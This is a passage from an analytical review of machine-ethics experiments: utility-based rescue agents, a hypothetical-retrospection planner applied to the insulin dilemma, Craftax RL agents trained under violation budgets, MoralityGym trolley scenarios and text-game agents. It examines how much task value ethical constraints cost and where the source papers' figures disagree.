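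The combined agent's utility rule seems a poor way to save lives. Assuming the total includes the assigned victim, the people rescued per mission divide as follows.

| Agent | Assigned victim | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.507 | 0.854 | 1.361 |
| Dutiful | 0.811 | 0.729 | 1.540 |

The combined agent stopped more freely, which saved 0.125 more of the other victims per mission but lost 0.304 of the assigned ones. Its rule checks whether picking up a nearby victim raises utility, but not whether the detour will make it too late for someone else. A planner that maximised the number of rescues over the whole mission would never do worse than the dutiful agent, because it could copy the dutiful agent's actions. The low figures for the utilitarian and combined agents are therefore evidence about short-sighted procedures, but little evidence about utilitarianism.

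The dutiful agent completed about as many assigned tasks as the deontic agent, because it stopped to help others only when it had time to spare. Its rules rank avoiding hazards first, then the assigned task, then helping others. This ranking worked well here, but it would also make the agent pass two people it could save if stopping for them meant failing to save the person it was assigned. Because the agent is limited to one extra rescue per mission, it may also leave people it has time to save.

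These figures depend on the deadline and the size of the zones. The researchers also note that the repair rules, which determine when an agent changes its plan, are specific to this domain.

### Whether to steal insulin

The rescue agents had fixed rules about when to help. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates complete policies using arguments based on several moral theories. It uses Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which means checking, for each possible outcome, whether the decision would still look defensible given what the decision-maker knew at the time.

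The insulin dilemma is a standard one. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and a new supply is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability $0.4^2=0.16$.

| | Wait | Take the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.15 |
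| Only Carla dies | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both die | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility, at −10 per death | −8.4 | −5 |
| Hal steals | never | always |
| Non-acceptability | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The planner uses two moral theories of equal rank, a utilitarian one and an absolute ban on stealing. For each possible outcome of each policy, it writes an argument that the policy was right even though it led to that outcome. It then looks for attacks on these arguments. A theory attacks an argument if an outcome of the other policy was better according to that theory, and the other policy could also have been expected to do better. The second condition prevents criticism based on luck alone.

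The utilitarian theory favours taking the insulin, so it can attack only the arguments for waiting. It attacks those in which Hal dies, because both people might have lived, but not the one in which he survives. The ban attacks every argument for taking the insulin. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the total probability of the outcomes under attack, counted once for each attacking theory. This gives 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing, so Hal waits. (The printed formula counts attacking arguments instead of theories. That would raise the figure for stealing to 3, because waiting has three possible histories, but it wouldn't change the decision.)

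The result depends heavily on how the utilitarian theory and the ban are ranked, because the higher-ranked one would block the other's attacks. Hal would steal if the utilitarian theory ranked higher and wait if the ban did.

With equal ranks, the planner almost always obeys the ban, because stealing always scores 1.0 while waiting scores only the chance that Hal dies. Even if stealing were certain to save both people, the planner would wait unless waiting was certain to kill Hal.

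### Why a longer version leads to theft

Kolker and colleagues also ran a more detailed version, in which the new supply is 200 minutes away and each step takes ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on his way into Carla's house. If he takes her insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. Hal's welfare and Carla's now count as separate theories with equal rank.

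The planner chooses theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. This seems to come from the risk that Carla dies, though the paper suggests it isn't zero because the insulin may not save Hal. Hal gets the insulin only if he survives one step, avoids arrest and survives another step, which has a probability of $0.4\times0.8\times0.4=0.128$. Carla then has to survive 18 steps, and her chance of dying is $1-0.9^{18}=0.85$. The product is 0.109. In another run, where Hal's welfare outranks Carla's, the reported welfare figures stay the same but the non-acceptability falls to zero. It wouldn't fall to zero if it came from Hal's own death.

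Adding the ban on stealing, again with equal rank, raises the figure to 0.237, which is 0.109 plus the 0.128 chance that Hal steals. Waiting would score almost 1, because Hal would almost certainly die. The planner therefore still chooses theft, although the same kind of ban prevented it in the two-hour version. The plan to steal now rates as more acceptable partly because Hal usually dies or gets arrested before he can take anything.

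Another theory allows stealing with compensation. Hal then leaves a large sum, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, and the non-acceptability is 0.147. That is $0.109+0.3\times0.128$. (The results table ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's in this run, but the sum works only if they rank equally, so the rank may be a misprint.)

### When cost can change the decision

None of these decisions involved the cost of the plan. Kolker and colleagues add costs and goals in an extension of the model, partly because an ethical policy might otherwise never finish its task. They give the example of an investment system that donates to charity until the business is bankrupt, which is the same problem as the car that gives way to an endless queue.

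The planner first discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds a budget. From the rest, it picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability and uses expected cost only to break ties, so ethics has lexical priority over cost within the budget.

The budget can still override ethics, because it applies first. Kolker and colleagues also assume that the budget excludes every policy with no chance of reaching the goal, which here is for Hal to have insulin. In their experiment, each step costs 1 until he has it, and the budget is 18.5. Waiting through all 20 steps costs 20, so the planner can't choose it, even in a run where the only moral theories are Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing, which both favour waiting.

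The planner instead picks the policy within the budget that is best for Carla. Her expected loss is 0.77 units of utility, compared with 1.10 when Hal steals in the runs without a budget and zero when he waits. The policy still has a non-acceptability of zero, because arguments against it can come only from other policies within the budget. A developer who saw only the zero might think there was no moral problem, even though the budget had removed the policy that both theories preferred.

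Cost can also decide between equally acceptable policies. When the only theories are Hal's and Carla's welfare, it makes no moral difference whether Hal leaves a large or a small sum for the insulin. Only steps add to the cost in the experiment, but if money did too, the planner would choose the smaller sum.

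## Experiments with learning agents

The planners in the driving simulations start with a complete model of the task and calculate the best policy that meets a requirement. A learning agent starts without a complete model, adjusts its policy by trying actions and collecting rewards, and usually ends up with a good policy but not the best one. Its measured loss therefore depends on how well the training worked as well as on how much value the requirement takes away.

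Let $V^*$ and $V_\rho$ be the best task values from the start without and with the requirement, and let $e_0$ and $e_\rho$ be the amounts by which the trained amoral and compliant agents fall short of them. Then

$$\text{measured loss}=(V^*-V_\rho)+e_\rho-e_0.$$

Only the bracketed term is the value lost to the requirement. The measured loss is too high if the compliant agent trained badly and too low if the amoral agent did. In the second case it can even be negative, as it was for the rescue agent that drove straight through hazards. An agent that doesn't fully comply also makes the loss look too low, because it may do better on the task than any compliant policy could.

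### Four ways to train a compliant agent

The most careful experiment so far is *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, an August 2026 preprint by Prabhjyot Singh, Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley. Their agents play Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and develops better tools. One play of the game is an *episode*, and its *return* is the total reward the agent collects. The researchers set up three dilemmas in which the wrong action was meant to earn more points.

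| Dilemma | What counts as a violation | What an unconstrained agent does |
|---|---|---|
| No killing | killing a cow, bat or snail | kills at least one in 95% of episodes |
| Sustainability | each unit of wood beyond eight per episode | takes about five units too many |
| Proportional force | killing a hostile creature more than five squares away | almost never does so |

An agent that may not kill can still eat by growing plants, so a good compliant policy exists.

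The first training method takes 10 points off for each violation. Depending on which of three enforcement rules applies, the episode ends at the first violation, ends at the fourth, or continues regardless of violations. The second method multiplies the 10-point penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10. The third sets a limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 on the average number of violations per episode. During training, the penalty for a violation rises when the recent average is above the limit and falls when it is below.

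The fourth method gives every episode its own budget of $k$ violations. For an episode with game return $R$ and $v$ violations, the agent's score is

$$u(R,v)=\sigma\big(12\,(k+\tfrac12-v)\big)\,R-v,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The factor $\sigma$ is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it is over. With a budget of one, an episode with a return of 34 scores 34 if the agent kills nothing, 32.9 if it kills one creature and −1.9 if it kills two. A strict version allows no violations and subtracts 10 for each one. These agents can also see their running totals, since the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

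Singh and colleagues trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting differing only in their random seed. They then tested every agent in the same version of the game, where violations carried no penalty and never ended an episode, and counted the violations over about 2,400 episodes per setting.

### What strict compliance costs

In the no-killing dilemma, the unconstrained agent averaged a return of 37.1. Agents that almost never killed averaged between 30.9 and 31.9, regardless of training method. Singh and colleagues put the loss at about 16%. The tightest average budget was 0.5, so the study has no strictly compliant agent trained with an average budget.

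The choice of enforcement rule made little difference. One killing was worth about 2.5 points of return (its shadow price) and the penalty was 10, so an agent had no reason to commit the three violations that the middle rule tolerated.

The six points may not be the true loss from not killing, even though several methods gave nearly the same figure. All the agents had the same network, learning algorithm and settings, so they may all have fallen short in the same way. For example, perhaps none of them learned to farm very well.

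In one robustness check, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 moved the per-episode agents' return on the no-killing dilemma by about 3 points, with no change in compliance. This purely technical change had about half as large an effect as the ethical requirement itself, which suggests that training matters a lot.

The proportional-force dilemma is an even clearer case. The unconstrained agent hardly ever broke this rule, so complying with it loses practically no value. Agents with the stated per-episode rule averaged 36.7, but a variant that learned its scoring rule from labelled pairs of episodes averaged only 35.2. None of the episodes it learned from contained more than one violation, and at high returns its learned rule scored three violations higher than one. If the difference of 1.5 is real, it comes entirely from training, but this variant's results varied so widely (±4.5)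 that it could be chance.

### Why averages cannot separate the methods

When Singh and colleagues plotted mean return against mean violations, all four methods fell along the same curve. They had expected this, because both means are sums over occupancies. An agent that counts its violations can behave differently from one that doesn't, but for any agent that counts, there is another that ignores the count and has the same occupancies, and so the same mean return and mean violations. A per-episode budget therefore can't give an agent a better pair of means than the best methods that consider only averages. If it seemed to, the most likely explanation would be that the other agents were badly trained.

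The means also don't show how violations are distributed across episodes. Suppose one agent kills a single creature in half of its episodes, and another kills five creatures in a tenth of them. Both average 0.5 killings per episode and so meet an average budget of 0.5. But in the worst tenth of its episodes, the first agent averages one killing, while the second averages five.

Singh and colleagues therefore compared agents with similar returns on this measure.

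| Agent (no killing) | Mean return | Episodes with more than one killing | Killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-weight agent has by far the worst tail. The per-episode agent also does better than the average-budget agent, but only by nine episodes in a thousand. The average-budget agent behaved as it was trained to, since its training did not require it to avoid a second killing in any particular episode.

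The preprint's tables give different figures for how often the per-episode agent killed anything, 48% of episodes in one and 56% in the other. The second table gives 48% for the average-budget agent, so the figure in the first may have been copied by mistake. If 56% is right, the per-episode agent killed in more episodes than the average-budget agent but stopped sooner, as one would expect of an agent whose budget expires at the end of each episode.

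To test whether the extra information about running totals was responsible, the researchers also gave it to fixed-weight agents. The information alone made little difference. The worst tenth averaged 1.12 killings at a return of 32.5, against 1.18 at 32.9 for an ordinary fixed-weight agent. However, this control never reached a return of 34.2, so it isn't directly comparable with the per-episode agent.

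The gap looks much bigger on the sustainability dilemma. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode budget and 3.73 under the average budget. But the preprint also reports that the per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of its episodes. Those episodes would make up the whole worst tenth, so its average should be at least two, not 1.14. Perhaps "exceeded" should read "reached", or the figures are averages over three very different runs. One run on this dilemma collapsed, so the result deserves less weight than the one for killing.

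### A larger budget that buys nothing

Raising the per-episode budget on the no-killing dilemma gave an odd result.

| Budget per episode | Mean return | Killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.15 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 34.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 33.24 | 2.10 |

Loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable score, but under looser limits the agents killed more in their worst episodes and earned no additional return. Singh and colleagues conclude that the temptation is in the first violation.

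Their own fixed-weight results cast doubt on this. With a weight of 0.1, the agent loses one point per killing, the same as a per-episode agent loses for each killing within its budget. The fixed-weight agent is therefore like a per-episode agent with an unlimited budget. It averaged 35.3 and killed three or more creatures in only 1.7% of episodes. Under the scoring rule with a budget of four, it would get about 33.7 even if all of those episodes broke the budget, while the agent trained on that rule would get at most 33.0.

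An agent thus apparently did worse at its own objective than one trained for something else. With three runs per setting, both this result and the flat returns could be due to chance. Further killings may well be worth something in Craftax, and the agents with bigger budgets may not have learned to benefit from them.

### Is an episode the right unit?

Singh and colleagues argue for counting per episode because good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature harmed in another. But it doesn't restore a creature harmed in the same episode either. A hundred episodes with one killing each leave as many dead cows as fifty episodes with two each. So the argument seems to support killing as few creatures as possible in total, however the deaths are spread across episodes.

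A per-episode budget makes more sense when harms get worse as they accumulate in one place. Taking five extra units of wood from one forest could ruin it, while taking one from each of five forests might not. A per-episode budget also makes sense when each episode affects a different person, such as a patient who has a claim not to be treated carelessly twice.

The researchers found that this protection did not reduce return any further. At these budgets the per-episode agent earned 2.90 points less than the unconstrained agent and the average-budget agent earned 2.72 less, but with uncertainties of 1.06 and 1.70, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point. In other games the protection could reduce return considerably. Suppose killing is worth 1 point per creature in nine episodes out of ten, and 10 points per creature in the tenth, when food is scarce. An agent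 allowed an average of 0.2 killings per episode can kill two creatures in each hard episode and none in the others, which gains it 2 points per episode on average. If it may never kill more than one creature in an episode, it can gain only 1.1 with the same average number of killings.

### Ranked norms in trolley problems

Craftax has one rule per dilemma. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on several rules at once in 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or robots. It can pull levers or push bystanders onto the track.

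The rules, or norms, form a ranking. Each norm $i$ gets a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well the agent kept it, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher one has the weight

$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_{j\ge i}w_j\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference that counts, for example 0.01. An improvement of that size in one norm then outweighs anything that could happen to all the norms below it. This is lexical priority built from finite weights, and the weights grow fast. With two norms the higher one has a weight of 200, and with seven norms, the most in any of the rankings tested, the top weight is about 2.1 trillion.

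In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people. Pulling a lever diverts it towards three others, and pushing a bystander in front of it kills only the bystander. The overall scores depend on which norm comes first.

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
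| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the third column, letting two more people die lowers the score by 0.002. A score close to 1 therefore shows that an agent kept the top norm, but shows very little else about its behavior.

Rosen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent. One learned only from the task reward. A second learned from that reward minus the moral cost, which was weighted by 50 according to the extended version of *MoralityGym*. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, received the moral cost separately and had to keep it within a limit of zero. The table compares them with an agent that acts at random.

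| Scenario | Task reward only | Cost subtracted | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever only, deaths ranked first | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.297 |
| Lever or push, personal harm ranked first | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.467 |
| The same, with possible self-sacrifice | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.955 |

The agents with the cost subtracted did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random behaviour in 13 of them.

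The value lost by complying can't explain all of these failures. In the lever-only scenario, going to a lever and pulling it to save lives should take only a few extra steps. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points, so the necessary loss is small, yet PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.024. A limit of zero may be part of the problem, because in most trolley problems somebody gets hurt whatever the agent does. If every death counts toward the limit, no policy can meet it, and a penalty that rises until the agent complies will keep rising forever. Rosen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

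Compliance can greatly reduce an agent's reward when it requires self-sacrifice. An agent hit by a trolley loses 100 points, and if it is hit before reaching the goal, it also misses the 100 points there. The agents whose reward had the cost subtracted and the CPO agents protected humans almost perfectly but protected themselves badly. The agents with only the task reward did the reverse. The actual losses are unknown because the paper reports only the moral scores, although the software also calculates each agent's average task return.

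The cost signal penalizes an agent only once per episode for breaking a norm such as "do not push", so further pushes add no penalty. Craftax's built-in achievement flags also register each type of killing only once per episode, so Singh and colleagues wrote their own counter to avoid this problem in the Craftax study.

### Text-game agents that stop making progress

A very large moral weight can stop an agent from doing its task at all. In the bachelor's thesis *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (Delft University of Technology), Lubbers (2023) trained agents on the text adventure *Suspect*. The language model GPT-2 proposed actions, and the agent learned to choose among them. Lubbers and fellow students rated the game's morally relevant actions by hand from −3 to +3 on five scales, such as care versus harm. An action's total value was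 its value for progress in the game plus a weight times its moral rating.

With a weight of 100,000, used to represent infinity, most agents quickly got stuck in a loop. The thesis is inconsistent about which ones. According to its results section, the agent with a huge weight on good actions and some weight on progress did move forward, but according to its discussion, all agents with extreme weights are almost certain to get stuck. At a more moderate weight of 10, the agents completed at most 3% of the game, compared with 7% for the amoral agent.

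Lubbers blames the open-ended choice of actions. For example, an agent rewarded for immorality can hit itself in almost any situation and never needs to do anything else. The same explanation would apply to good deeds. If an agent can repeat a kind act forever, and each repetition is worth more than the whole game, then looping is the best policy and more training wouldn't fix it, as with the endless queue of merging cars.

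By contrast, an agent with a huge weight on *violations* can avoid them all and still have many actions available, which it chooses between based on the task. Ethical embedding can therefore use a large weight without stalling the agent's progress on its task, as long as the agent can't collect moral rewards indefinitely.

The thesis is weak evidence about how much value is lost. It covers one game and a few runs of 10,000 steps, and one run at a moderate weight reached only about 1%. The text-game agents were also poor players to begin with. Lubbers recounts that the paper introducing the test environment, Jiminy Cricket, reported that agents could be made to behave more morally without performing worse, but those agents completed only 3.64% of their games on average. An agent that makes so little progress may lose almost nothing because it never reaches a point where a moral rule restricts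 it, and a better player might lose much more.

Rating actions one at a time also makes an agent short-sighted, like Arkin's governor. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues point out that earlier methods gave each action a fixed moral score and ignored the moral value of the states the action might lead to.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) avoids training a new agent for every moral weight. Its agents first learn to maximise reward in 134 text games. During play, classifiers assess the available actions and steer the agent's choices, and the developers can adjust how strongly they steer. The comparison is cleaner because every point on the trade-off curve comes from the same trained agent. But that agent learned to play without steering, so it can't plan around the actions it will have to avoid. An agent trained under the restriction from the start might lose less reward.

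### Blended rewards and moral categories

Several of these agents learned from a single number that combined points and penalties. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, a 2026 paper by Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik, objects to combining them on philosophical grounds. They argue that calling an action morally right or wrong requires a moral standard separate from the agent's own goals. In reinforcement learning, the natural candidate is a separate moral reward function, and the morally right policies are those that maximise it.

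Knoks and Slavkovik's main example is a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), which learned not to eat ghosts. A program inferred the agent's "constrained" rewards from demonstrations of good behaviour. These rewards penalise eating ghosts but also include a bonus for clearing the board, which is the aim of the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral, because its rewards represent neither morality nor self-interest.

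The Craftax results support part of this. The agent with a fixed weight of 0.1 killed something in about three quarters of its episodes, which was roughly the right thing to do according to its blended reward. Nobody would want to use that reward as a moral standard. But Singh and colleagues knew which part of it was the penalty, and they counted violations separately, regardless of what the agent had learned from. The categories get blurred when a program infers a single mixed reward that nobody can separate into its parts, not when someone adds two known numbers.

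The objection also doesn't help predict which agents will behave well. In MoralityGym, the blended reward produced the best moral scores throughout, while PPO-Lagrangian, which kept the moral cost separate, mostly did worse than chance. In Craftax, the average-budget agents also kept violations separate from points, but had a slightly worse tail than agents whose score multiplied the two. Separate rewards therefore help people judge an agent and see how much value it loses by complying, but they don't guarantee that it learns to comply.

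Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a fixed ranking of values gives each moral consideration the same relative importance in every situation, whereas most philosophers, like Ross, think it varies. This objection applies even when the rewards are separate. The trolley scores are rigid in this way because the score for minimising deaths always lies between 0 and 1, however many people are on the track. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, an agent that pushes one person to save a million gets almost the same score as one that pushes one person to save five.
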